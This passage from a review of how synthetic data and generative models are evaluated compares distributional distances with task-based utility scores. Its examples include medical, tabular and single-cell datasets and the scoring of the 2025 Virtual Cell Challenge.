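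Deo and colleagues scored three generators of blood-vessel scans. The diffusion model came first on the task with 0.91, followed by a VAE with 0.86 and a GAN with 0.67. The GAN beat the VAE on several distances. The diffusion model was often slightly ahead on the distances too, so the task and distance rankings clearly differ only in second and third place.

### Fidelity and utility in tables of records

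Researchers who generate synthetic tables usually call closeness to the real data "fidelity" and usefulness in an analysis "utility". Snoke and colleagues call roughly the same two properties general and specific utility. Fidelity measures often cover much less than the full joint distribution.

*OmniSynth* (Zhu, Doremus and colleagues, 2026) presents a toolkit for health records that includes typical measures of fidelity and utility. The fidelity measures are the average Hellinger distance between the histograms of single columns, the average difference in correlations between pairs of columns, and two tests of how easily a classifier can tell real rows from synthetic ones. The main utility measure is the gap in accuracy between models trained on real data and models trained on synthetic data, both tested on real data. The toolkit also compares how reliable the predicted probabilities are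 and which variables matter most for the predictions.

In tests on deliberately damaged health tables, some measures failed to respond to the errors they were meant to detect. The correlation measure, for example, barely fell in a test designed to disturb the relationships between pairs of columns. A fidelity score that includes correlations can therefore miss changes in them.

#### Malware

da Silva, Kreutz and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Instability in Synthetic Data Evaluation with a Super-Metric in MalDataGen*, compared fidelity with utility on tables that describe Android apps, some of them malicious. They used ten generators and five datasets with equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps. For utility, they trained classifiers on synthetic apps and measured recall and F1 on real ones. They computed eight fidelity metrics in four groups: distances, associations between columns,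 similarity of features, and comparisons of several variables together.

The correlation between a given fidelity metric and utility was positive for some generators and negative for others. A researcher who found that a metric predicts utility for one generator could therefore draw the wrong conclusion by using it the same way for another.

But these correlations were computed separately for each generator, so they show whether a generator's data are more useful on the datasets where its fidelity is better. They don't show whether the generator with the best fidelity on a given dataset is also the most useful, which is what someone choosing a generator for that dataset needs to know. With only five datasets, the sign of a correlation can also easily change by chance.

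da Silva and colleagues propose a weighted combination of the eight metrics, which had a more stable correlation with utility. They chose the weights for each dataset to make that correlation as strong as possible, so the improvement is partly built in. A test on a new dataset with the old weights would be more convincing.

#### School records

Inoue and Yasutake (2026), in *What Fidelity Metrics Miss*, studied synthetic records of Japanese pupils' study time. The ReLEAF platform holds the real records and gives researchers a synthetic version to explore. Researchers can then ask the platform to run a particular analysis on the real records and return the result.

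In an earlier pilot of the platform, four researchers submitted 25 such requests, and on average 36% of their findings held in the real data. The pilot measured fidelity by applying the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two distributions, to summaries such as the mean, median and maximum in each period. Groups of pupils with similar fidelity scores differed widely in the share of findings that were confirmed.

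The low share is worrying, but there is no baseline to compare it with. Some findings from one real group of pupils would also fail to replicate in another, especially with so few pupils, and nobody measured how many findings would.

Inoue and Yasutake looked for a specific fault in the synthetic data that the fidelity score could not detect. For four yearly cohorts of about 120 pupils, they linked pupils with similar study patterns each week and counted the separate groups this formed. In two cohorts, the average number of groups in the synthetic data was close to that in the real data. But over the term, the number varied between 2.6 and 4.9 times as much in the real data as in the synthetic data.

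The synthetic records also showed the wrong timing of study. Synthetic pupils studied more in the week of the mid-term examination, as one might expect, but the real pupils did not. An analyst who wanted to know how study patterns change around examinations would have been misled by the synthetic records and might never have asked for the right analysis of the real ones.

Part of the cause is that the platform protects privacy by releasing summaries of the real records, which language models use to write the program that generates the pupils. One summary adds up study time over all weeks and another adds it up over all times of day, so neither shows how one week differs from the next. Many different school terms fit the same summaries, so the real one cannot be identified from them.

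In a separate experiment with university records, a generator that preserved each week's distribution and the rank correlations between weeks reproduced the variation to within 3.5%. A Gaussian with the right means and covariances did much worse, and its average number of groups was off by 28% to 143%. Inoue and Yasutake did not test whether this fault explains why so few findings held in the pilot.

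#### Medical records

*Synthetic but Not Realistic* (Kuo, Gallego and Jorm, 2026) tested four generators on 50,000 simulated adults at risk of heart disease. Because the data were simulated, the true relationships between the variables were known. The generators were a GAN trained to reduce an approximate Wasserstein distance, a version of that GAN combined with a VAE, a diffusion model, and a model that repeatedly masks parts of a record and fills them in.

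The fidelity evaluation relied mainly on comparing histograms by eye and did not include MMD or W2. All four generators reproduced the general shape of each variable's distribution, but the diffusion and masking models produced too little variation in some variables, such as body mass index.

Kuo and colleagues then fitted a standard model of five-year risk to each synthetic dataset and tested its predictions on the real records. They divided the population into fifths by how disadvantaged their areas were, and computed the calibration error for each fifth. This error is zero if predicted risks rise in step with actual ones. They also ran a program that infers which variables affect which others, and counted the links that differed between the synthetic and reference results.

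| Training data | Calibration error, range over fifths | Wrong links, median |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.04 to 0.08 | – |
| GAN | 0.15 to 0.35 | 18 |
| GAN with VAE | 0.58 to 0.99 | 26 |
| Diffusion | 0.22 to 0.80 | 32 |
| Masking | 0.04 to 0.45 | 16 |

Over the whole population, the GAN's calibration error was 0.048, slightly lower than the 0.065 from real data. Within each fifth of the population, its error was at least three times as high as its overall error. A doctor who used the model for patients from one kind of area would get less reliable risk estimates than the overall figure suggests.

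The histograms were a poor guide to the other results. The masking and diffusion models had the same visible fault, but the masking model had the fewest wrong links and the diffusion model the most. The diffusion model also greatly exaggerated how much several risk factors matter, while the other three were closer to the real estimates. The masking model's 16 wrong links and the plain GAN's 18 are too close to rank the two with confidence.

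Like Riasat's tumour experiment, this is evidence against evaluating a table one column at a time, but it provides little evidence about a distance computed on all columns together.

### Where distance predicts usefulness

In some comparisons, the distributional metrics agree with task performance. Ravuri and Vinyals note that an earlier study of smaller GANs found that classifiers trained on the generated images improved as FID improved. In a simulation by Xu and colleagues, the generator with the smallest distances also produced the best classifiers.

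Distance is most likely to be a good guide to task performance when generators differ greatly in quality. In *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions*, Arroyo Galende, Almodóvar and colleagues (2026) added noise during training to protect privacy. They measured fidelity with FID and several other scores, and utility by training models on synthetic data and testing them on real data. As the noise increased, the VAE lost both fidelity and utility faster than the GAN and the diffusion model. A user who chose a generator by fidelity would probably have avoided the VAE, and that would also have been the right choice for utility.

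Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh (2026), in *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training*, used a diffusion model at 16 different settings to generate 275,472 images of seven kinds of skin lesion. They used each of 16 metrics to select a training set from these images, trained a classifier on it, and compared its performance with that of a classifier trained on a random selection of the same size. They measured performance with the F2 score, which gives more weight to finding every case than to avoiding false alarms.

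No metric worked for every kind of lesion. Selecting synthetic images by FID produced the best classifier for vascular lesions, but it was no better than random selection for dermatofibroma, a rare growth with only 92 real training images.

Kumarasinghe and colleagues then combined the metrics separately for each lesion, weighting each metric by how well it had worked. On a separate test set, their method beat random selection by about 0.03 in average F2, while FID selection beat it by about 0.015. The improvement over FID did not appear with a second type of classifier. The setting with the best FID also produced the pictures closest to the training photographs, which may increase the risk of copying a patient's picture.

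Scoring individual images can also help. *Interpretable Similarity of Synthetic Image Utility* (2025) selected generated medical images by their similarity to real ones. Classifiers trained on the selected images could perform better on real endoscopic, skin and retinal images than classifiers trained on a random selection. In a study that Kumarasinghe and colleagues cite, pediatric dermatologists approved or rejected each generated image, and a classifier trained on the approved images did better than one trained on all of them.

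A distance can also become more relevant if it compares similar samples. *Training-Free Metrics for Synthetic Object Detection Data* (2026) argues that a single FID, KID or CMMD does not account for the number and size of objects in each picture or which types occur together, all of which matter for training an object detector. The paper proposes comparing real and generated pictures within groups that share such properties, and adding a penalty when the mix of groups is wrong. This resembles computing W2 separately for each drug instead of pooling the cells.

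### Useful data that differ on purpose

Sometimes the best training data don't follow the real distribution. In the glaucoma task, healthy eyes outnumber diseased ones by 30 to 1, and the generated images balanced the two classes. A generator that matched the real proportions would have left the imbalance in place. The correction would look like an error if judged by the distance between the whole training set and the real data.

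Dataset distillation adjusts a small set of artificial images until a classifier trained on them performs almost as well as one trained on the full dataset. Adamkiewicz and colleagues explain that these methods optimise directly for usefulness and can work with a fraction of the original number of images. The artificial images don't have to be typical of the real ones, since each has to carry much more information for the classifier.

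Training on unrealistic pictures can also prepare a classifier for unusual conditions. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) adds generated pictures in altered styles to the training data so that the classifier classifies corrupted images better. These pictures make the training data less similar to clean photographs, but the classifier will also be used on corrupted ones.

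Adding images from an ordinary generator to real training data can improve task performance even when the generator has a poor distance score. *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance* (2026) trained six networks to map land cover in satellite images. Real training images had an FID of 2.1 against the test images and gave an average F1 of 76.5. Adding generated images raised FID to 21.3 and F1 to 77.6, although the generator had the worst FID and the worst human ratings when judged alone. The gain is small, and because the enlarged set still contained all the real images, the result does not show that the generated images could replace them.

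*Discriminative Span as a Predictor of Synthetic Data Utility via Classifier Reconstruction* (2026) reports a correlation of +0.52 between a Fréchet distance and the best F1 score classifiers reached, so larger distances tended to go with better results. The classifiers learned from synthetic examples of the target class and real examples of everything else. Synthetic examples can help with this task if they clearly show what separates the target class from the rest, even if they are not typical of that class.

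Useful generated images are also often easy to tell from real ones. *Exploring the Equivalence of Closed-Set Generative and Real Data Augmentation* (2025) trained networks to distinguish real from generated images in several collections, and they were right more than 98% of the time on full images. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?* (2026) also found generated images easy to distinguish from real ones, even when they came from recent generators and looked photographic. It then trained a classifier on correctly labelled generated images and wrongly labelled real ones. The classifier performed poorly on real images, which a test on generated images alone would not have shown.

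## Scores tied to a task and their own faults

A user who cannot trust a distance can score the task directly. One way is to run the intended analysis on the generated data, as in "train on synthetic, test on real". Another is to keep an ordinary error measure but change the weight it gives each part of the data.

### Weighting the genes that matter

In *Diversity by Design*, Mejia, Miller and colleagues (2025) asked why predicting the average of all treated cells did so well in benchmarks of cell models. This prediction is the same whichever gene the researchers altered, so it contains no information about any particular treatment. They attribute its high scores partly to what they call signal dilution. A typical treatment changes few genes, so the average is nearly right for all the others, and those others dominate any error measure that counts every gene equally.

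Their weighted squared error for one treatment is

WMSE = Σᵢ wᵢ (μᵢ − μ̂ᵢ)²,

where μᵢ is the real average activity of gene i, μ̂ᵢ is the predicted average, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. To find the weights, they compute a t-score for each gene, which compares its activity under this treatment with its activity under all the other treatments. They drop the sign, rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1, square them, and divide by the total. A gene with a tenth of the highest score gets a hundredth of the highest weight.

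In the earlier example, a drug changes 20 of 2,000 genes by 0.5. We now also assume that the rescaled t-scores are 1 for those 20 genes and 0.05 for the rest. The table compares three models.

| Model | Plain squared error | Weighted squared error |
|---|---|---|
| A: predicts no change | 0.0025 | 0.200 |
| B: 20 genes right, all others off by 0.1 | 0.0099 | 0.002 |
| C: 20 genes right, 500 others off by 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.013 |

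Plain squared error favours model A, which finds none of the responding genes. Weighted error ranks B first, as a biologist would. But it also ranks C far ahead of A, although a laboratory that followed up C's predictions would test 520 genes to find the 20 that respond. Weighted error penalises false changes only slightly, though an error restricted to the 20 responding genes would not penalise them at all.

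Mejia and colleagues tested the measure's sensitivity on two widely used datasets. In one, researchers activated genes singly and in pairs, and in the other they silenced genes one at a time. Mejia and colleagues started from the overall average and corrected the 25 most distinctive of 8,192 genes for each treatment. The weighted error responded much more strongly than the plain error.

They also retrained GEARS, a neural network that uses known relationships between genes, once with plain squared error and once with the weighted error. On unseen pairs of activated genes, training with the weighted error reduced that error by a factor of 2.5. The median of a weighted form of R² rose from −0.068 to 0.555, on a scale where the overall average can never score above 0. Some of this gain comes from using the same weights in training and testing. But an unweighted correlation, computed on the genes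 that distinguish each treatment, also improved.

The gain was smaller for genes whose silencing was not in the training data. For those genes, the retrained GEARS beat the overall average only on the 5% of treatments with the most responding genes. *Needles in the Haystack* (2026) reports that weighted training also improved several other families of models on independent metrics.

Palla, in *Virtual Cell Perturbation Metrics Reloaded*, objects that such weights depend on the dataset and on how researchers split it. Including the test treatments when setting the reference leaks test information into the score, but using only the training treatments makes scores from different splits hard to compare.

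### Fixing both ends of the scale

A weighted error of 0.013 means little by itself. An evaluator can make it readable with a negative control, which contains no information about the treatment, and a positive control, which is about as good as the data allow:

scaled score = (error of negative control − error of model) / (error of negative control − error of positive control).

A model scores 0 if it does no better than the negative control and 1 if it matches the positive one. For the positive control, Mejia and colleagues split the cells from each treatment in half and use one half to predict the other.

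Controls also test the metric itself. In the dataset of silenced genes, with 64 cells per treatment, plain squared error ranked the real half-sample below both the untreated cells and the overall average. Each half held only 32 cells, and the noise in thousands of irrelevant genes outweighed the signal in the few that responded. For one weak treatment, the changes in the two halves were almost uncorrelated across all genes but agreed closely on the five that responded. Weighting restored the expected order, with real data first and untreated cells last.

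A correlation score can fail the same check for another reason. Benchmarks often use the correlation between the predicted and real changes from untreated cells. If all treated cells differ from untreated ones in some shared way, perhaps because the procedure stresses them, predicting the overall average gives a high correlation for every treatment. Mejia and colleagues simulated 10,000 datasets and found that the score for predicting this average rose with the size of the shared difference (r = 0.54). When they varied the shared difference in the two real datasets, the corresponding correlations were 0.63 and 0.58.

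They propose measuring changes from the average of all treated cells instead. Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues (2025) recommend the same reference point in *Systema*. They found that, across ten datasets, simple averages performed about as well as CPA, GEARS and scGPT, a network pretrained on millions of cells.

### A distance built from a decision

A weighted error still takes no account of what the user will do with the prediction. Zhao, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Distributions by Measuring Differences That Affect Decision Making*, define a distance from the decision itself. Let ℓ(x, a) be the loss from taking action a when the outcome turns out to be x. The lowest average loss that a decision-maker can reach by choosing one action in advance is

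H(P) = min over a of E ℓ(x, a).

The simplest version of their H-divergence is

D(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q),

where (P + Q)/2 is an equal mixture of the two distributions. On the mixture, a single action has to serve for both. If some action is best for P and also best for Q, this costs nothing and D is zero. Zhao and colleagues prove that D is positive exactly when P and Q have no best action in common.

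Suppose 30% of a hospital's patients will develop a complication that does 10 units of harm. A drug prevents it, but the side effects do 1 unit of harm to every patient who takes it. Without the drug, the expected harm per patient is 10 times the chance of the complication, so the drug is worthwhile if that chance is above 10%. Model A's estimate of that chance is 60%, and model B's is 8%.

For model A, treating everyone is the best action under the model, the real distribution and the mixture, so D is 0. Under model B, the best action is to treat nobody, which costs 0.8. In the mixture the chance is 19%, so the best action is to treat everyone, which costs 1. D is therefore 1 − 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The last column repeats the calculation for a drug that costs 4 units.

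| Model | Predicted chance (really 30%) | W1 | D, drug costs 1 | D, drug costs 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 0.30 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 8% | 0.22 | 0.1 | 0 |

B scores better than A on W1, W2 and MMD whatever the drug costs. With the cheap drug, a hospital that followed B would treat nobody and lose 3 units per patient instead of 1. With the expensive drug, B leads to the right decision and A to the wrong one. The evaluator therefore has to know the costs to rank A and B on the task, and a change in the costs can reverse that ranking.

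D also does not measure how much the hospital loses. A model with a predicted chance of zero would lead to the same mistake as B, but its D would be 0.5 for the cheap drug. If the decision is already known, it is simpler to report the extra loss from acting on the model.

Squared MMD is an H-divergence in which the action is to choose a list of features and the loss is four times the squared distance from that list to the features of x. The best choice is the average of the features under the distribution, called the kernel mean, so two distributions share a best action only if their kernel means are equal. Choosing a kernel therefore means choosing a decision problem, though rarely one that the user faces.

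Zhao and colleagues found that a suitable loss made statistical tests better at detecting differences between samples. They also used the method to find which facts about a person best predict income. The top five included race when errors on high earners counted for more, and marital status when errors on low earners counted for more. *R-divergence for Estimating Model-oriented Distribution Discrepancy*, a later paper by Zhao and Cao, builds a related measure around the model that someone intends to train.

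### The 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge

These constructions suggest simply deciding what matters and scoring that. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a biology research institute, tried a similar approach in a public competition. It measured about 300,000 human embryonic stem cells after silencing 300 genes, one per cell, and invited teams to predict the results. Of these genes, 150 were for training, 50 for a public test and 100 for a private one (Yan, Wu and colleagues, *PRiMeFlow*, 2026). Over 1,200 teams submitted predictions, according to the Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up*.

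The organisers combined three scores. The differential expression score (DES) measured whether a model found the right sets of raised and lowered genes. PDS measured whether each predicted effect was closest to its own real effect, here on the scale where 1 is best and 0.5 is chance. The organisers included mean absolute error (MAE), which covered every gene, to catch faults that the other two might miss.

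Almost every model did worse on MAE than the baseline, which predicts the average cell. The leaderboard did not penalize models for falling below that baseline, so a model that was slightly worse could become much worse without losing points. The leading teams concentrated on PDS and DES.

The winning team, from BioMap Research, trained its model directly on PDS and DES, with a small weight on MAE. It reported that purely AI-based methods did not consistently beat statistical baselines on DES and MAE, so it gave the model two simple statistics as extra inputs: how often each gene responds in the training data and the gene's average activity. The runner-up noticed that PDS carried about twice the weight of DES in the final score and designed its entry accordingly. The third-place team multiplied all its predicted effects by a constant chosen to raise PDS.

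### Why exaggeration raised the discrimination score

In *Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score*, the third-placed team (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces the effect of this constant to the distance that PDS uses. In the challenge, this was the L1 distance, the sum of absolute differences over genes.

For example, suppose silencing gene 1 actually changes the activity of genes 1 and 2 by (4, 0), and silencing gene 2 changes it by (0, 1). A model predicts (1, 0.5) for silencing gene 1, which has roughly the right direction but is much too small.

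| Multiplied by | Prediction for gene 1 | L1 distance to real effect of gene 1 | L1 distance to real effect of gene 2 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.75 |
| 3 | (3, 1.5) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.25 |
| 30 | (30, 15) | 41 | 44 | 20.5 |

The original prediction is closer to the wrong effect because a small prediction is close to any small effect. Multiplying it by 3 corrects the match and reduces the error. Multiplying it by 30 makes the prediction absurd, but the match is still correct, so PDS stays perfect. MAE should have ruled this out, but the leaderboard scored an error of 20.5 no worse than one just below the baseline.

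For a very large multiplier c, the distance from a prediction p to a real effect Δ is

Σⱼ |c pⱼ − Δⱼ| = c Σⱼ |pⱼ| − Σⱼ sign(pⱼ) Δⱼ,

provided that no pⱼ is zero. The first term is the same for every real effect, so the ranking depends only on the second. That term is large if the prediction has the right sign for the genes that change most. With Euclidean distance, the ranking comes to depend on the inner product of the prediction and each real effect.

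Scaling can also make a good prediction match the wrong gene. Suppose the model predicts (0.1, 1) for gene 2, which is almost exact. Multiplying the prediction by 30 puts it at a distance of 31 from the real effect of gene 1 and 32 from that of gene 2, so it now matches gene 1. In the challenge data the gains outweighed such losses, and Liu and colleagues found that average PDS rose steeply with the multiplier and then levelled off.

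One test used the effects of silencing 115 genes in a leukemia cell line as predictions for the stem cells, and scored them with several distances. With L1 or Euclidean distance, PDS was barely above 0.5, which is about what random predictions would score. With cosine similarity, which compares directions and ignores size, the same predictions scored almost 0.8.

Giving each prediction exactly the right length did not help. The distance from a prediction to a very weak effect is about the length of the prediction. In Euclidean distance, a prediction of the right length therefore has to point within 60 degrees of the true effect to be certain to land closer to it than to a weak, unrelated effect.

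Liu and colleagues recommend either using cosine similarity or fixing the length of each prediction before computing the distance, which is a stricter test. They attribute the behaviour to the distance and reject the idea that scaling hacks the score. That is fair for direction, because scaling adds no information and can only reveal a direction the model already had right. But someone who wants to know how active a gene will be can't use the scaled values.

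The argument for ignoring the size of an effect is that it is hard to reproduce. Two standard ways of processing the same raw counts gave effects with similar directions but very different sizes. A user who cares about the strength of a response would need a separate score for it.

### The seven-metric prize and the next challenge

During the competition, the organisers saw that MAE no longer affected the ranking. They thought it would be unfair to change the rules midway, so they added a separate Generalist Prize of $100,000. They took the 50 final entries with the highest scores on the original metrics and ranked them on seven metrics: the original three, AUPRC, and three correlations between predicted and real effects. The entry with the best average rank won the prize.

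Ranking by MAE had no floor, so exaggerated predictions now lowered a team's rank. However, a team still had to do well on the original three scores to be considered. None of the seven metrics measured the distance between populations of cells, although the winner, Altos Labs, used a model that generates whole populations.

The 2026 challenge scaled all six of its metrics from 0, for predicting the average response, to 1, for a replicate of the real cells. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) entered the challenge with a largely automated research system, described in *Human-Steered Recursive Improvement in a Month-Long Virtual Cell Research Campaign*. One metric, a squared error, gave 0 for any error above a fixed threshold. All their early entries scored 0 on it, so they could not tell from the official result whether a change had made the predicted sizes better or worse.

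They added the raw error to their own local score. A few days later, they made their largest single gain, from about 0.13 to 0.18 on the overall scale, with an entry that modelled the size of each response separately from its direction. A floor limits how much one very bad score can lower an average, but it also removes any incentive to improve a bad prediction if its score would still be below the floor.

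### Do deep models beat simple baselines?

The choice of score has also led to a dispute about whether deep learning helps with this problem at all. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) tested seven deep learning models. Five were foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on data from many cells. They used the dataset in which researchers had activated 100 genes individually and 124 pairs of genes. The models trained on all the single-gene activations and half of the pairs, then predicted the effects of activating the other pairs.

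The simplest baseline added the measured effects of the two genes in each pair. Every deep model had a clearly larger error, measured as Euclidean distance over the 1,000 most active genes, than this additive baseline. In a second test, on genes whose silencing was not in the training data, no deep model consistently beat a linear model or the average of the training treatments.

Reviewers of the preprint by Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues objected that it said too little about how the deep models were trained, which left overfitting as a possible explanation. For the published version, the researchers asked the models' developers to review the code. CPA's developers sent a correction, but it made CPA perform worse.

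Miller and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep Learning-Based Genetic Perturbation Models Do Outperform Uninformative Baselines on Well-Calibrated Metrics* that the metrics are at fault. They applied positive and negative controls to 13 metrics on 14 datasets. Squared error and the correlation of changes from untreated cells often failed to separate the controls properly, while weighted and rank-based metrics separated them consistently. On the metrics that properly separated the controls, deep models beat the average, untreated-cell and linear baselines, and in some cases the additive baseline.

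In the talk *Benchmarking perturbation predictions*, which discussed this work, Huber and Ahlmann-Eltze (2025) listed drawbacks for every choice of genes to score. Noise can swamp the signal when all genes are included. Scoring only the genes that respond most leaves no negative examples, so it can't reveal falsely predicted changes. They also suggested predicting outcomes that matter more directly, such as how fast cells multiply.

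Signal dilution explains well why the overall average has such a low error, but it explains another result from Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues less well. They looked for interactions, where activating two genes together changes a third by more or less than the sum of their separate effects, and found 5,035 in the real data. The test scored models on which individual responses they could pick out, so thousands of unchanged genes could not hide a success. No deep model did better than predicting the untreated state.

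*Where Simple Baselines Fail* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two sides. For each treatment, it measures how much of the range between the negative and positive controls a simple baseline covers. Across nine datasets, baselines nearly solved about 40% of the cases and did poorly on about 30%. The deep models did better than the baselines on that 30%. They recovered which genes respond and in which direction, but not by how much.

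An average over all treatments can hide this. Suppose a deep model scores 0.10 better than the baseline on the 30 treatments that the baseline cannot predict and 0.05 worse on the other 70. Its average is then 0.005 worse, even though it is the better choice for those 30 treatments.

Most of the resistant treatments produce unusual responses, which deep models may still predict badly in absolute terms. *A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (2026) found that one family of models was reliable only for responses close to those in its training data. This is a limitation of the models, so a better metric would not remove it.

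Which treatments are hard to predict also depends on the score. In *Knowledge Graphs and Reasoning LLMs for Finding Simple Yet Effective Transcriptomic Perturbation Predictors* (2026), treatments with weak effects were harder to predict as measured by correlation, because noise obscured the direction of the effects, whereas strong treatments were harder as measured by squared or absolute error, because larger effects left room for larger errors.

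Simple methods remain competitive in some settings. *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models Across Four Datasets* (2026) reports this for predicting how a new group of cells responds to a known stimulus. A recent review, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*, describes the dispute as unsettled and recommends choosing metrics by the intended application.

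### Classifiers, thresholds and small samples

Even when an evaluator knows the task, the choice of classifier can decide the result of a "train on synthetic, test on real" evaluation. Suppose an item has two features, each equally likely to be −1 or 1, and its label is positive exactly when they are equal. A generator gets the features right but assigns labels at random.

A linear classifier can get at most three of the four combinations right under this rule, because no straight line separates the two labels. A simpler classifier that uses only one feature is right half the time, whether it trains on real or synthetic data, so the synthetic data appear perfect. A decision tree that uses both features would reach 100% after training on real data and about 50% on average after training on the synthetic data.

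A list of responding genes depends on a significance threshold. Suppose a drug changes a gene's mean expression by 0.25 standard deviations, and the experiment has 200 treated and 200 untreated cells. The expected test statistic is 2.5, just short of the 2.58 needed for a p-value of 0.01. The gene would be listed in about 47% of experiments, so two repeats would give different results for it about half the time. A perfect model can therefore score higher or lower by chance.

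Small samples affect PDS as well. *Score Distributions, Not Cells* (2026) tested an alternative that trains a classifier to identify which treatment a whole population of cells received. On real cells, the classifier identified the treatment more reliably than PDS. This advantage appeared on one dataset as cells became scarce, and on the challenge data it was present even when all the cells were used. But the classifier can identify only treatments in its training data, so it can't score a prediction for a new one.

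A benchmark's choice of cases can make a task look easier than it is. In *Rethinking Perturbation Prediction Baselines*, Sun, Zhu and Chen tested a rule that predicts each gene's most common response, regardless of which gene the researchers silenced. The rule's accuracy was between 0.62 and 0.80 on curated benchmarks but fell sharply on the full, unfiltered data.

The same task score can also favour different models on different data. Wang and colleagues first ran their own copy of the 2026 challenge's grader on two other cell lines, and its results correlated at only 0.24 with the official scores. One later entry gained 0.012 on the official version but lost 0.010 on the local one. They traced this disagreement to differences in how many RNA copies the experiments had counted per cell. They eventually raised the correlation to about 0.8 by rebuilding the local test as official results arrived.

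### Errors that no listed task covers

Most scores for predicted cells compare averages. Palla points out that this leaves out differences between cells under the same treatment. Those differences may matter little for silenced genes in a uniform cell line but could matter more for drugs or for tissue with many cell types.

Suppose a drug raises a gene's expression by 2 standard deviations in 10% of cells and has no effect on the rest. A model predicts a rise of 0.2 in every cell. The predicted average is exactly right, so the model scores perfectly on MAE and the average-based PDS. But an oncologist might want to know whether the drug affects every tumour cell or only one in ten. If the untreated values follow a standard Gaussian, the real treated population has a variance of 1.36 and the predicted one has a variance of 1, so the W2 distance between them is at least about 0.17.

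The 2025 challenge may have produced a more extreme case. The winning team trained on averages over cells and repeated each output to supply the many cells that DES requires. If the copies were exact, the best-scoring entry had no variation between cells. This would have been easy to detect with MMD, but it might have improved the W2 score.

A distributional metric is therefore still a useful check for faults that nobody thought to list. It can also distinguish generators of very different quality. Yan and colleagues, from the team that won the Generalist Prize, tested their generator PRiMeFlow on cells treated with 188 drugs. They varied its guidance, a setting that controls how strongly the named drug influences the generated cells.

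| Model | Guidance | MMD on genes | Share of responding genes recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRiMeFlow | 1 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| PRiMeFlow | 3 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| PRiMeFlow | 5 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Similar model on principal components | 1 | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| Similar model on principal components | 5 | 1.4 | 0.10 |
| CPA | – | 2.4 | 0.007 |

MMD correctly ranks PRiMeFlow first and CPA last, but it predicts gene recovery poorly within a single model. As guidance increased, PRiMeFlow's MMD more than tripled, while the share of genes recovered hardly changed. For the model on principal components, stronger guidance worsened MMD slightly but more than doubled the share of genes recovered. A developer could use MMD to reject weak generators and gene recovery to choose the guidance strength.

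### Training for both

Instead of choosing between the two kinds of score, *PerturbCellRL* trains a generator on both. It starts from a finished model, has it generate cells, gives each cell a reward, and adjusts the model to produce more cells like those with high rewards. The main reward for a generated cell x is

r(x) = E‖x − y‖ − E‖x − z‖,

where y is another generated cell and z is a real treated cell. A cell earns more for being near real cells and less for crowding together with other generated ones. The paper proves that, under suitable conditions, following this reward reduces the energy distance between the two populations.

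The energy distance changes little when a few cells are bad. If 5% of the generated cells come from a wrong distribution and the rest are perfect, the energy distance is 0.05², or 0.25%, of what it would be if they all did. *PerturbCellRL* therefore adds two rewards for individual cells. The support reward penalises cells with unusually extreme gene activity. The pathway reward penalises cells that lack the expected response in known groups of related genes.

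The full method improved energy distance, MMD and sliced W1 in every test. On the data with activated genes, it lowered the error in average gene activity but slightly lowered the discrimination score. The table shows the results for pairs in which neither gene was activated in the training data. Pathway agreement is a rank correlation between predicted and real changes in groups of genes.

| Further training | Energy distance (lower is better) | Pathway agreement | Discrimination score |
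|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.640 | 0.760 | 0.914 |
| Population reward only | 0.598 | 0.763 | 0.882 |
| Pathway reward only | 0.638 | 0.776 | 0.938 |
| All three rewards | 0.596 | 0.766 | 0.891 |

Training on the population reward alone brought the generated cells closer to the real ones overall but made it harder to tell which treatment they represented. The pathway reward gave the best discrimination score but barely changed the energy distance. Combining the rewards recovered only part of the lost discrimination, so a user who mainly wants to tell treatments apart would do better with the pathway reward alone.

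The trade-off did not appear on every dataset. On a dataset of silenced genes, with a different starting model, the full method improved all nine of the paper's metrics. On a set of drug combinations, the discrimination score rose from 0.878 to 0.898, but with only seven test conditions this is the smallest possible increase, the result of one condition moving up one place. None of the nine metrics measures the share of responding genes recovered, so the results don't show whether the extra training helps a biologist who needs a list of those genes.
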